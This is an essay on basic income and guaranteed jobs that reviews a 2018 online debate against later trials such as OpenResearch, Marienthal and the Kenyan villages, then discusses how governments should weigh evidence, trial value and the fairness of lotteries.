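Readers described job schemes in other countries. One German said that employers paid long-term unemployed people a euro an hour for "one-euro jobs" while the state covered their social security, and that companies used these jobs to replace properly paid staff. A second German answered that the work had to be in the public interest and could not compete with private firms, so most of it was in places such as schools and universities. Another commenter reported that a trial of guaranteed employment in Paltamo, Finland, had cost the government more than paying unemployment benefit.

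These stories suggest how a jobs scheme could go wrong, but they are weak evidence about its effects. None had a comparison group, and two people who knew the German scheme disagreed about who could use it. The first German said the state could also force people on benefits to take jobs, which makes the scheme a poor guide to a voluntary guarantee. The cost of the Paltamo trial does not show whether its participants were better off.

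Alexander listed groups who seem happy without a job, including pensioners, students, aristocrats and himself during a year off after medical school. One commenter pointed out that he had picked only impressive aristocrats, and that rich parents worry a lot about heirs who do nothing. Most people on the list also chose their leisure or had plenty of money, so their happiness is weak evidence of how happy a long-term unemployed person would be on $10,000 a year.

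His case against guaranteed jobs was mainly about incentives. A private firm can dismiss a bad worker, and an unhappy worker can leave, but he argued that a scheme open to everyone could not dismiss people and that workers with no alternative could not leave. He thought a government short of money would then let working conditions deteriorate, because that is easier than failing to send out basic income payments. He predicted that the jobs would be "very bad".

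He also thought a secure basic income would give people time to retrain, look for a better job, start a business or care for relatives. The economist Scott Sumner, who preferred to subsidise low wages, replied on Econlib that a basic income would be close to the poverty line, so people living on it would still struggle with rent and medical bills. He added that work also produces the things people buy.

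### Checking the $250 billion

Alexander argued that a basic income was affordable, citing an article suggesting that higher taxes on the rich could raise about $250 billion a year. He said this would pay $10,000 a year to the poorest 10 per cent of Americans. The United States then had about 325 million people, about 250 million of them adults.

| Who receives $10,000 a year | Number of people | Yearly cost |
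|---|---|---|
| Poorest tenth of adults | 25 million | $250 billion |
| Poorest tenth of everyone | 32.5 million | $325 billion |
| All adults | 250 million | $2.5 trillion |
| Everyone | 325 million | $3.25 trillion |

The sum is right for adults alone but $75 billion too low if children are included. More importantly, a basic income goes to everyone, so it costs ten times as much before taxes recover any of it. Alexander assumed that taxes would cancel the payment for people above the poorest tenth, but a tax on the rich would let someone a fifth of the way up the income scale keep the whole $10,000.

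The government could recover the payment by taxing what people earn. In that case:

break-even income = payment ÷ tax rate on earnings

At a tax rate of 50 per cent, people would gain from the scheme until they earned $20,000, so it would help far more than a tenth of adults and cost far more than $250 billion. For people to break even at $10,000, the tax would have to take every dollar they earned up to that point. The original calculation left out this choice between a high cost and a weak reward for work.

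### How many people stopped working?

The commenters disagreed most about how many people would quit their jobs. One expected to spend a basic income "mostly just playing a lot of video games". A programmer who was happier at work than perhaps 95 per cent of people was still tempted to design games instead, and inferred that around 90 per cent of people would quit.

Alexander thought the vast majority of people would keep working. He had once shared the programmer's view, but the blogger Ozy changed his mind by pointing out that someone with a $100,000 job could have $10,000 a year by working one year in ten, and almost nobody chooses to do this.

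Ozy's argument is good evidence about well-paid people but weaker evidence about everyone else. A cleaner who earns $20,000 a year would have to work half the year to earn $10,000, so the cleaner has never had the chance to get that income without working. Some people also work full-time only because their employer doesn't offer shorter hours.

A large American trial has since tested the question. From November 2020, two non-profits paid 1,000 people chosen by lottery $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 others $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in parts of Texas and Illinois. Their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40 per cent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) combined surveys with employers' records in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, a study for the research group OpenResearch.

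In the revised results from January 2026, 63 per cent of the control group were in work, and the payments reduced that share by 4.1 percentage points among recipients. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and earned about $1,800 less a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The programmer's 90 per cent was therefore far off for a payment of this size and length, but the commenter who expected to play video games was right about how people would use the time, because leisure increased more than any other activity.

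Most of the productive uses that Alexander had hoped for did not appear. The average spell out of work lasted 0.8 months longer, but people did not end up in better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but not detectably more likely to start one. Education did not increase significantly overall, though the estimates were larger for people in their twenties. Time spent on childcare did not change.

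Other trials have mostly found smaller effects on work:

| Trial | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 4.1 points fewer in work |
| Compton Pledge, California | About $450 a month for 2 years | Moderate fall in income other than the payments |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | $400 a month for about 10 months | None detected |
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | $333 a month for 6 years | None detected among mothers |
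| Basic-income pilot, Germany | €1,200 a month for 3 years | None detected |
| Village trial, Kenya | About $22 a month for up to 12 years | No overall fall, but a move into self-employment |

In the German pilot, a charity began paying 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had low to middle incomes in June 2021. The German Institute for Economic Research reported in 2025 that recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average, like the comparison group. This is good evidence against mass resignations, but the pilot was so small that it could easily have missed a modest fall like the American one. If the standard deviation of weekly hours were 12, the standard error with about 120 recipients would be more than an hour.

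The Kenyan trial is much larger and pays people in extreme poverty. Researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to monthly payments for twelve years, monthly payments for two years, a single lump sum or nothing. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people receiving money worked as much as before overall, though some had moved from working for others to running small businesses. A little money may let someone with no savings buy a first stock of goods to sell. A worker in Dallas is much less likely to be kept from earning more by the lack of such a sum.

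### Two readings of the American pilots

Two reviews published in 2026 seem to contradict the OpenResearch result. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. They report that the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomised trials with published employment results.

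Only four of those 30 trials had 500 or more recipients. A trial with 100 people in each group has a standard error of about 7 percentage points for employment, compared with 1.7 in the OpenResearch trial. If each result is weighted by one over its variance, the OpenResearch trial should count about as much as 17 trials of that size. A simple average would give every trial the same weight. Small pilots can also lose touch with many of their participants, whereas OpenResearch interviewed 96 per cent in its final main survey.

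The advocacy group Economic Security Project went further in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), concluding from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. The memo combines randomised trials with non-randomised comparisons and participants' own accounts. Many of the pilots began during or soon after the pandemic, when employment was recovering anyway. Judging by the better evidence, a large monthly payment to low-income Americans probably modestly reduces how much they work, while smaller payments may have an effect too slight to detect.

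### What the experts expected

Researchers also collected forecasts for the OpenResearch trial. Forty-three economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and about 94 users of the Social Science Prediction Platform answered the questions about employment. The survey closed in March 2024, before the first results came out that July, according to the platform's record of it, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers* (Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, 2023). The table gives the median forecast for the last year of payments, so its results differ a little from the averages above.

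| Outcome | NBER economists | Platform users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | −0.5 points | −0.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Hours worked a week | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Hourly wage | +$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.20 |
| Enrolled in post-secondary education | +2.9 points | +3.5 points | Less than +0.5 points |
| Looking for work | −2.8 points | Not asked | +7.0 points |
| Yearly earnings in employers' records | −$700 | $0 | −$2,700 |

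As with nudges, the forecasters were too optimistic. They correctly expected people to work slightly less, but they also expected gains in wages and education that did not happen. Economists' forecasts varied widely, so a minister who consulted only one economist could have got a very different answer from another.

The economists' worst prediction was about job hunting, where they got the direction of the effect wrong. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have overlooked the approaching end of the payments, which gave people who had stopped working a reason to look for a job. They would not have that reason under a permanent basic income.

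In 2018, anyone who looked up earlier trials could have guessed the direction of the results better than most of these forecasters did. The American income experiments that began in the late 1960s had already found modest falls in employment and earnings.

### Did the money improve people's lives?

Alexander thought it obvious that lack of money makes poor people unhappy, and cited problems his patients described, such as a broken car they could not afford to repair. The OpenResearch trial gives this view limited support. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but the gain was no longer statistically significant in the second, and by the end the estimate was slightly below zero. Stress, mental health and food security followed a similar pattern, so a twelve-month study would have reported that the payments worked.

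The results also do not confirm Sarris's fear that money without work makes people miserable. About four in every 100 recipients were out of work because of the payments. Even if losing the routine of a job had lowered the wellbeing of those four by one standard deviation (SD), the average across all recipients would have fallen by only 0.04 SD, which the trial could barely have detected.

The German recipients reported greater satisfaction and better mental health. They lived alone, and the German trial had fewer recipients and larger payments than the American one, so the two trials do not necessarily conflict. But the German result is a reason not to assume that every gain from cash will fade as it did in Texas and Illinois.

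The most direct American evidence on children comes from Baby's First Years, a study that began in 2018 and randomly assigned 1,000 low-income mothers of newborns to receive either $333 or $20 a month. When the children were one, tests on some of them suggested that the larger payments had increased a type of brain activity associated with later thinking skills. At age four, however, the researchers found no significant effect on the children's language, thinking skills, behaviour or brain activity. Many families in both groups had also received government payments during the pandemic, which may have made the difference between the groups matter less.

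Parents in the OpenResearch trial spent more on their children, but the children did not do substantially better at school. Parents who received the larger payments reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because these parents were watching them more closely. Neither trial has followed the children into adulthood, when some benefits of childhood programmes first appear.

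### Were guaranteed jobs useless or harmful?

The best test of the claim that guaranteed jobs would be miserable took place in Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian municipality that includes the old factory settlement of Marienthal. In the early 1930s, social scientists studied what happened to people in Marienthal after the factory closed and most of them lost their jobs. In October 2020, the public employment service began offering a job to every Gramatneusiedl resident who had been out of work for a year or soon would be.

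Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a social enterprise that did projects for the municipality. The employment service adapted the jobs to people's needs and paid at least the wage set by collective bargaining. People could refuse a job without losing their benefits, according to a 2023 briefing from INET Oxford, but nobody who finished the training turned one down.

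Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the scheme in three ways. They paired similar people among the first 62 participants and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months before the other. They also compared the municipality with a weighted average of similar towns, using weights they had published in advance, and compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns.

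After three or four months in work, the early starters were much better off than those still waiting. They had more money and security, more structure to their day, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. On scales from 0 to 1, the main effects ranged from about 0.1 to 0.65, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. Outcomes that should not have changed so soon, such as physical health and willingness to take risks, stayed about the same, which suggests that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

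The random comparison in Marienthal lasted only a few months, and early gains can fade quickly, as they did in the OpenResearch trial. The Marienthal gains largely persisted in later years. That finding depends on the comparison with other towns, which is more open to bias, but the two comparisons gave similar results at the start.

Some people fear that guaranteed jobs replace ordinary ones, as the first German commenter said of one-euro jobs. If every guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment in the municipality would have risen from 3 to about 4.5 per cent, an increase large enough to detect. Kasy and Lehner found no systematic increase, and long-term unemployment almost disappeared. Eligible people also did more unsubsidised work than similar people elsewhere.

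The commenter's concern about Paltamo's cost was reasonable. In its briefing, INET Oxford had forecast that a year of the Austrian programme would cost €29,841 per person, slightly less than the roughly €30,000 for a year's unemployment benefits. In practice, the employment service's spending temporarily rose by 28 per cent, though costs fell after the first 18 months as more people found unsubsidised work. Participants' extra income matched the extra spending.

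None of this shows whether the benefits came from working or from the higher pay. In a trial in Bangladesh that separated the two, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees paid work and others a similar amount of money without work. The work improved mental wellbeing considerably more than the money alone. This supports Sarris's view that a job can be worth more to people than its wage, though the difference may be smaller outside a refugee camp, where people have more ways to fill the day.

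Alexander's prediction of "very bad" jobs was wrong about Marienthal, but participants there could refuse the work and keep their benefits, so the jobs had to be good enough to attract them. Alexander's main worry was that people would lose that choice if a government replaced benefits with guaranteed jobs. He also doubted that the work would be worth much to anyone but the participants, and measures of their wellbeing do not test that.

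### The 2025 dispute over cash

By 2025, the results of the American cash trials had disappointed many of their supporters. One trial in Denver gave one group of homeless people $1,000 a month, a second group a large first payment followed by $500 a month, and a third group $50 a month. After ten months, a little under half of the people in each group were living in a home of their own. Without the $50 group for comparison, the larger payments would have seemed highly effective.

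In August 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had expected more from cash, reviewed the Denver trial, Baby's First Years and the OpenResearch results in The Argument. She concluded that giving money to poor Americans had not brought the lasting improvements in health, employment and child development that people had hoped for. In *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, the researcher Jack Landry (2024) had already offered explanations for the "lack of downstream effects" in the pilots and considered what could still justify a guaranteed income.

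Defenders of cash replied that the aim is to relieve poverty. Few people would abolish state pensions if they learned that pensions do not improve pensioners' mental health. On this view, the trials measured only side effects, as the earlier income experiments had.

The OpenResearch figures support that reply. Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. Their households earned about $3,200 a year less, which left them roughly $8,200 better off. Vivalt and colleagues also point out that people chose to use part of the money to work less, which suggests they valued the time. The lost work cost the government only about 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid out.

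But the reply changes what supporters have to show. Many had promoted cash as an investment that would pay for itself by making adults healthier and children more successful, and the American trials give little support to that claim. A government that wants to improve four-year-olds' development should look at other programmes first. Cash does reliably give families more money this year, and governments have to decide whether that is worth the taxes.

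### Which kinds of argument did well?

| Kind of argument | Example from 2018 | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | "I would stop working, so most people would" | Badly wrong about how many, right about more leisure |
| Observed behaviour | Few people choose to work less now | Right that most would carry on, but no help in estimating the small fall |
| Calculation | $250 billion pays for the poorest tenth | Right for adults, but left out how taxes would recover the money from others |
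| Mechanism | Security leads to better jobs, study and care | Mostly wrong in the American trial |
| Mechanism | Guaranteed jobs will be miserable | Wrong in Marienthal, untested where people cannot refuse |
| Foreign experience | One-euro jobs and Paltamo | Right that costs can rise at first, poor guide to the benefits |
| Psychology of work | Jobs provide purpose and company | Supported in Austria and Bangladesh |

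Observed behaviour was a better guide than introspection because it recorded choices people had actually made. It's easy to imagine a free afternoon and forget what keeps people at work, such as colleagues, ambition and the wish for a better flat. Surveys that ask people what they would do with a basic income probably have the same weakness.

Alexander's hopes for better jobs and retraining failed at a later step, as long chains of reasoning often do. People did have more money and a little more time, but many also needed a suitable course or an employer willing to pay more, which the payments didn't provide. His argument about miserable jobs also went wrong, because he assumed, without stating it, that workers would have nothing else to live on.

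Sarris's argument did better, although he supported it mainly by citing some psychologists. Alexander accepted that many studies had found unemployed people to be unhappy, but reasonably suggested that this might be because they are poor and others look down on them. Trials were needed to show that work itself could help.

These scores come from a single debate, and several of the predictions were too vague to be clearly wrong. For example, "the vast majority" would have been consistent with employment falling by 1 point or by 20. If Alexander and his readers had given numbers, it would be much easier to tell who had understood the problem best.

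### What the trials cannot show

Sarris warned in 2018 that a pilot with an end date tests only a temporary payment. People who know the money will stop have good reason to keep their jobs. In the OpenResearch trial, the reduction in work grew over time, then shrank somewhat near the end, when recipients also looked harder for jobs. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work more than the trial payments did.

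Under a standard economic model, a 30-year-old who received $1,000 a month for three years would save about 90 per cent of it and spend only about $95 a month more than someone in the control group. The recipients saved very little, so they seem to have treated the temporary payments much like ordinary income. That makes the trial a better guide to a permanent payment than the theory would imply, though it can't show how people would plan a whole working life around one.

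The Kenyan trial tested the effect of expecting future income. After two years, villages promised twelve years of payments had received the same amount as villages promised only two, so they differed only in what people expected next. The villages expecting ten more years of payments had noticeably more new businesses and higher business revenues. A promise of future income can therefore change behaviour before the money arrives, but Kenyan villagers may respond to it quite differently from American employees.

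No trial has yet shown what happens when everyone in a rich country receives a basic income. Alexander hoped that so many workers would leave the worst jobs that fast-food chains would have to raise pay or buy robots. One thousand recipients scattered across two states are too few and too spread out to have that effect. Nor can they cause landlords to raise rents, which another commenter had seen happen in a town where the army gave soldiers a fixed housing allowance.

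Donors funded the OpenResearch payments, so the trial measured how people respond to receiving money but not to the higher taxes that a national scheme would need. Paying every American adult $10,000 a year would require about $2.5 trillion annually in new taxes or cuts to other spending, and taxpayers might respond by working less or more.

The trial also left out some of the people Alexander cared about most. His first argument was that a basic income would spare disabled people from having to prove that they cannot work. The charities excluded anyone who received federal disability insurance, or whose household received disability-related income support, to avoid putting their benefits at risk. The trial therefore provides no evidence on this argument, which was perhaps his strongest.

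A national job guarantee raises different problems. Marienthal's scheme needed about 60 jobs in a labour force of around 4,000, and researchers and officials designed it carefully together. A scheme of the same relative size in the United States would need roughly 2.5 million jobs, and many more in a recession. An employment office that can find worthwhile work for 60 people it knows by name may not be able to do so for thousands who arrive in the same month.

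## What should a government do when good evidence is missing?

A government considering a national job guarantee has no trial of one to consult, but it still has to either introduce the guarantee or leave things as they are. It should estimate a programme's effect from its prior and whatever evidence exists, but its decision should also depend on the programme's cost, the size of the benefit if it works, and how easily the government can stop it. A government can sensibly fund a cheap programme that will probably fail if success would be worth a great deal, or reject one that will probably work if failure would be a disaster.

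### The case for testing first

Buck and McGee (2015), in *Why Government Needs More Randomized Controlled Trials*, argue that a government that launches an untested programme is already experimenting on people, but without a control group to show whether it is helping or harming them. They wrote for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which pays for randomized trials. Good intentions and a plausible story are not enough, they say, because both have misled governments before. In 2003, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to run a prison-visit programme like Scared Straight. That same year, reviewers concluded that such visits probably increase offending. Hormone therapy improved women's cholesterol, as doctors expected, but in one large trial it raised their risk of stroke by 39 per cent.

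Most tested programmes also have little or no effect, so a government that skips the test will probably waste its money. The waste may continue for years, since a programme soon has staff and clients who would object to losing it. In 1996 the US Congress began spending $50 million a year on sex education that taught abstinence. Four trials found no evidence that the programmes affected teenage pregnancy, but Congress raised the budget to $75 million in 2015.

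Buck and McGee reject the usual excuses for not running trials. A trial can cost $100,000 or less if public agencies already record the outcome, as they do with school test scores and hospital admissions. Buck and McGee would like at least 2 per cent of every programme's budget to go towards trials. They also reject the complaint that trials are slow, because any study of a five-year outcome takes five years, whether or not it is randomised.

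That answer is correct about other kinds of study, but a government can also act without one. The wait for results can be very long. In the 1990s an American experiment called Moving to Opportunity offered poor families housing vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. The children's test scores did not significantly improve, and many people considered the experiment a disappointment. About twenty years after it began, researchers found that children who were under 13 when their families got a voucher were earning 31 per cent more than the control group. The abstinence case also weakens the argument for trials a little, because Congress had the results and ignored them.

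### The status quo is also a choice

Yglesias objects that requiring a test before any change favours existing policy, which may never have passed a test either. Some decisions also cannot wait for a test. A new governor, for example, has to appoint education officials, and Yglesias would choose people who have worked in Mississippi or another state with promising results. He would do so even though he thinks it fair to predict that Mississippi's success will prove overhyped or hard to repeat.

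His contrast between the professor and the governor on phone bans relies on the same point. "We don't know" is a good answer for a professor to give a student, but a governor who gives it has still decided to let pupils keep their phones.

One of the better studies of phone bans available when Yglesias wrote in December 2025 came from Florida. Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025) reports that in the second year of the state's ban, test scores rose 1.1 percentiles more in schools where pupils had used their phones a lot than in schools where they had used them little. According to The New York Times' *Did School Cellphone Bans Work?* (2026), two-thirds of American states restricted phones in schools within about three years. All of them acted before the largest study appeared.

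That study, *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), covers schools that make pupils lock their phones in a pouch all day, of which there are 4,600 according to Education Week (2026). The pouches greatly reduced phone use, but the average effect on test scores was close to zero, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. Discipline problems increased and pupils' wellbeing fell in the first year, but in later years the discipline problems faded and the effect on wellbeing became positive.

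A governor who banned phones to raise test scores would therefore have been disappointed. But the average harm was small, and a school can drop the policy before the next term. Early action also made the study possible, because Allcott and colleagues relied on differences in when schools adopted pouches. If the states had chosen by lottery which schools went first, the comparison would have been more convincing at very little extra cost.

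### What is a study worth?

In decision theory, the "value of information" is how much doing a study first is expected to improve the outcome of a decision. ACTA's *Pre trial VOI analyses to guide trial prioritisation and data collection*, an introduction for people who run clinical trials, describes it as the chance of making the wrong decision multiplied by the resulting loss.

Suppose job coaching costs $1,000 a person and brings benefits worth $3,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance that it works is 30 per cent, the expected benefit is $900, so adopting it loses $100 a person on average. Without more evidence, the labour minister should say no. But there is a 30 per cent chance that coaching works, in which case saying no forgoes a net gain of $2,000 a person. Knowing for certain whether it works is therefore worth 0.3 × $2,000, or $600 a person.

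If the programme has a 90 per cent chance of working, adopting it gains $1,700 a person on average, so the minister should say yes. The 10 per cent chance of wasting $1,000 a person is an average loss of $100, so knowing for certain whether the programme works would be worth only $100 a person.

| Chance that coaching works | Expected gain from adopting it | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect knowledge |
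|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$700 | Reject | $200 |
| 30% | −$100 | Reject | $600 |
| 33.3% | 0 | Either | $667 |
| 50% | $500 | Adopt | $500 |
| 90% | $1,700 | Adopt | $100 |

Knowing whether coaching works is most valuable when the minister is torn between the two choices. Here that happens when the probability that coaching works is 33 per cent, rather than 50 per cent, where the minister is least sure whether it works.

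Real trials sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose a trial gives a positive result for 80 per cent of programmes that work and for 5 per cent of those that don't. If the minister initially thinks the programme has a 30 per cent chance of working, a positive result raises that chance to 87 per cent and a negative one lowers it to 8 per cent. The minister would follow the result either way, and the trial is worth $445 a person. If the minister starts at 90 per cent, a negative result lowers the chance only to 65 per cent, still well above the 33 per cent threshold for going ahead. The minister would go ahead regardless, so the trial is worth nothing. Graves (2023) points out in *Welfare Analysis Meets Research Prioritization* that research is not worth pursuing if no plausible finding would change the decision.

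These values are per person, so a trial is worth more for a larger programme. At a 30 per cent chance, a $2 million trial pays for itself if the programme would reach about 4,500 people or more. A town with 300 unemployed people shouldn't pay for its own trial, but a national ministry should.

Buck and McGee's 2 per cent is a poor guide to what any single programme should spend, although it might be about right as an average. IDinsight, which does this kind of analysis for social programmes, suspects that organisations sometimes wrongly pay for a study just because they feel uncertain, and at other times wrongly refuse one because they think they already know what works.

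The possibility of harm also lowers the expected gain. Suppose coaching has a 50 per cent chance of working, a 40 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of doing each person $5,000 of harm, perhaps by pushing people into jobs that soon end. The expected gain then falls from $500 to zero.

### Delay and the power to stop

Waiting for a trial has a cost if the programme works. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent and coaching would serve 10,000 people a year for ten years. A trial takes three years and costs $2 million, including whatever the control group loses. Treating money in later years as worth the same as money now, the minister's options compare like this:

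| Policy | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 |
| Adopt now without a trial | $50 million |
| Wait for the trial, then decide | $52 million |
| Adopt now, run the trial alongside, and stop if the result is negative | $67 million |
| Adopt now, run the trial alongside, but never stop | $48 million |

Waiting for the trial is only slightly better than adopting the programme without one, and waiting would be worse if the trial took five years instead of three. The best option by far is to start the programme and test it at the same time, as long as the government will end it if the results are bad.

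Buck and McGee's example of abstinence education is a reason to doubt that a government will end a programme after a negative result. In the coaching example, if the programme has even odds of success, starting now is better than waiting unless the programme has more than a 78 per cent chance of surviving a negative result. This suggests that the risk of persistence has to be quite high to justify delay at those odds. If the chance of success is only 30 per cent, the minister should wait, because each year of early coaching loses money on average.

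A programme's design can make it easier to stop. A law can include an end date, so that the programme closes unless legislators vote to renew it, and a ministry can hire advisers on short contracts. Some policies are much harder to undo. A government can end a coaching scheme within months, but people who retire early because of a new pension rule may never work again. The minister should be willing to wait longer for evidence before adopting a policy of that kind.

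### Why anyone would draw lots

So far, the value of a trial has depended only on what the minister learns from it. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) show in *A Theory of Experimenters* that learning alone is not enough to explain why people randomise.

Suppose the minister can test coaching in half of the country's towns and wants to learn as much as possible, judged only by their own prior beliefs. The minister would gain from running the experiment, and would pick the towns that seem likely to teach them the most, perhaps by pairing towns with similar unemployment and coaching one of each pair. Choosing the towns by lottery can't do better in the minister's own judgement, because a lottery averages over many possible lists of towns, and that average can't be more informative than the best list.

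The minister usually has to convince others as well, such as a finance ministry or an opposition party. An opponent who suspects that the chosen towns have better managers will learn nothing from good results there. If the minister picks the towns by lottery, the opponent knows in advance that good managers are as likely to be in the towns left out as in the towns chosen.

Banerjee and colleagues represent this with a decision-maker who tries to maximise:

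λ × (expected result under their own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected result under the least favourable prior in the audience)

The weight λ (lambda) that a decision-maker gives their own prior is 1 if they ignore the audience and lower if they need its agreement. With a lottery among N participants, the best design falls short of always making the right choice by at most √(1/N), on a scale where 1 is the gap between a policy that always succeeds and one that never does. With any fixed list, the shortfall is at least (1 − λ) × d, where d measures how much doubt the list leaves in the most sceptical listener. A larger sample reduces the lottery's maximum shortfall but doesn't change the fixed list's minimum. In an example with d equal to 1/8, a minister who gives equal weight to their own prior and the sceptics' (λ = 1/2) will do better with a lottery once there are more than 256 participants.

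With only a handful of towns, choosing by hand which ones get the policy may be better than a lottery, which could easily put all the booming towns in the same group. Experimenters sometimes redraw the lottery until the groups look similar, and Banerjee and colleagues find that a moderate number of redraws reduces credibility only slightly. Assigning people by alphabetical order is riskier than it looks, since a sceptic may think that names are related to the outcome.

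The result assumes that sceptics commit to their doubts before the draw. The economist Maximilian Kasy had earlier assumed that they see the draw first, in which case randomising does not help, because an opponent who has seen the draw can always find some difference between the two groups of towns. A minister who wants the trial to settle an argument should therefore get opponents to agree beforehand to the draw and to what would count as success.

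Banerjee and colleagues note that the audience can also stand for the decision-maker's own self-doubt. Decision-makers have reason to doubt themselves because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether one likes the conclusion. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's experiment gave more weight to good news than to bad. A minister who launched a coaching scheme will want it to succeed and may choose promising towns without meaning to. Choosing the towns by lot prevents this. Other officials may also be more open to persuasion than cynics think. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which strong evidence shifted the attitudes of local officials across the United States.

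### Who has to prove what?

People who want trials first put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new programme. The philosopher Douglas MacKay reaches a similar position from a different argument in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (MacKay, 2020). He argues that people have a claim to the best proven policy that their government can afford and sustain without violating anyone's rights. This will often be the existing policy, because only an alternative known to work better in that place can replace it.

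The expected-value calculation has no such preference for existing policy. It puts the threshold for action wherever the two possible mistakes balance:

chance of working needed = loss from wrongly adopting ÷ (loss from wrongly adopting + loss from wrongly rejecting)

Wrongly adopting job coaching costs $1,000 and wrongly rejecting it costs $2,000, so it is worth adopting if the probability that it works is above $1,000 ÷ ($1,000 + $2,000), or one in three. A minister who refuses to act until 95 per cent sure that a programme works is treating wrongly adopting it as 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. That might be right for a policy that could kill people, but not for job coaching.

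The burden of proof should therefore depend more on what is at stake than on whether a policy is new. If an old programme and a new one each cost $1,000 a person and have a 20 per cent chance of working, the only reason to favour the old one is the cost of closing it. A policy that forces people to do something still needs a stronger case than an offer they can refuse, because being forced is a harm even when the policy works. People who propose policies are also likely to be optimistic, so a finance ministry should check whether a claimed 50 per cent chance of success is really 25 per cent.

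### Acting and learning together

A government that can't afford to start a programme everywhere at once can draw lots to decide which places go first. Researchers call this a phased roll-out, or a "stepped wedge" design. Suppose the ministry wants coaching centres in 40 towns but can open them in only 10 towns a year. It draws the order at random, and the towns still waiting serve as the control group. After three years, 10 towns are still waiting, so the ministry can measure effects up to three years after the start. Those towns get their centres in the fourth year, which leaves no control group, so the ministry can't measure an effect that takes five years to appear.

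Buck and McGee recommend phased roll-outs as a compromise for politicians who can't refuse a programme to anyone permanently. But if the ministry promises that every town will eventually get coaching, it commits itself to finishing the roll-out even after a bad result. It would be wiser to tell the later towns that they will get coaching only if the early results justify it.

Zambia introduced a cash grant in this way in three poor, remote districts. Families with a child under five received about $12 a month, roughly enough for one extra meal a day. The ministry could not afford to pay every eligible family immediately, so it randomly chose some to start in January 2011 and others to wait.

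Where a programme has more applicants than places, the ministry can hold a lottery among them, as Oregon did with Medicaid. This allows a longer comparison than a phased roll-out, because the losers may never get a place. A lottery can't show the effects of a policy that has to apply to everyone, such as a tax or a minimum wage, and Buck and McGee accept that governments need other methods for those. FSG's *Overcoming the Seductive Logic of Randomized Control Trials* objects more broadly that schools and other services improve when many changes work together, not when officials choose the most successful programmes from a list. A phased roll-out can still test a package of changes, but it won't show which of them mattered.

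### When is a lottery fair?

Deciding by chance who gets help can look heartless. In 2010 New York City randomly chose which applicants would get help from Homebase, a programme that tries to prevent homelessness with services such as money for overdue rent. The trial was controversial, as MacKay recounts in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*.

MacKay defends randomising when the relevant experts reasonably disagree about which policy is better, a condition he calls "policy equipoise". Under this condition, nobody in the trial gets a policy that the government has good reason to think is worse. Picchio argues in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?* that the same principle should guide trials in poor countries.

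In one study, participants thought it less appropriate to compare two policies in a trial than to impose either one on everybody. They may have wanted everyone to be treated equally, but MacKay points out that this can leave some people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose policy A would give people a benefit of 8 and policy B a benefit of 6, and nobody yet knows which is better. If the government imposes B on everyone, the half who would have received A in a trial get 6 instead of 8, the other half still get 6, and the government never discovers that A is better.

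A lottery is harder to justify when the government already knows that the programme helps. MacKay and Cohn (2023), in *Public Policy Experiments Without Equipoise*, think one can be fair when there is not enough for everyone, but only under strict conditions. The government must not be able to divide the benefit into smaller but still useful shares. The people in the lottery must have equally strong claims to the benefit, and stronger claims than people outside it. Nobody should wait longer than the shortage requires.

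The last condition limits phased roll-outs. If Zambia's ministry had found the money to pay the waiting families early, MacKay and Cohn say it should have paid them, even if that ruined the study. They also doubt that Moving to Opportunity met the condition of equal claims, because officials probably had enough information to give vouchers to the families in the worst housing. A ministry that could rank applicants by need therefore has to decide how much need to ignore for the sake of better evidence. It can reduce the conflict by admitting the neediest applicants without a lottery and drawing lots among the rest, though the trial would then show only how the programme affects people in less need.

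People have weaker grounds for complaint when the government doesn't owe anyone the benefit. Ontario's basic income pilot offered single people up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year, compared with 8,472 under the usual policy. The pilot was clearly better for recipients, but the province did not know whether it could afford to pay everyone, so MacKay and Cohn think it was acceptable to choose recipients by lottery.

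### What officials look for

In a poll of American voters reported in Results for America's *RFA Evidence Based Policymaking Survey Topline* (2026), 75 per cent said that evidence about what works should influence policy a lot, but only 13 per cent said the same of policymakers' gut instinct.

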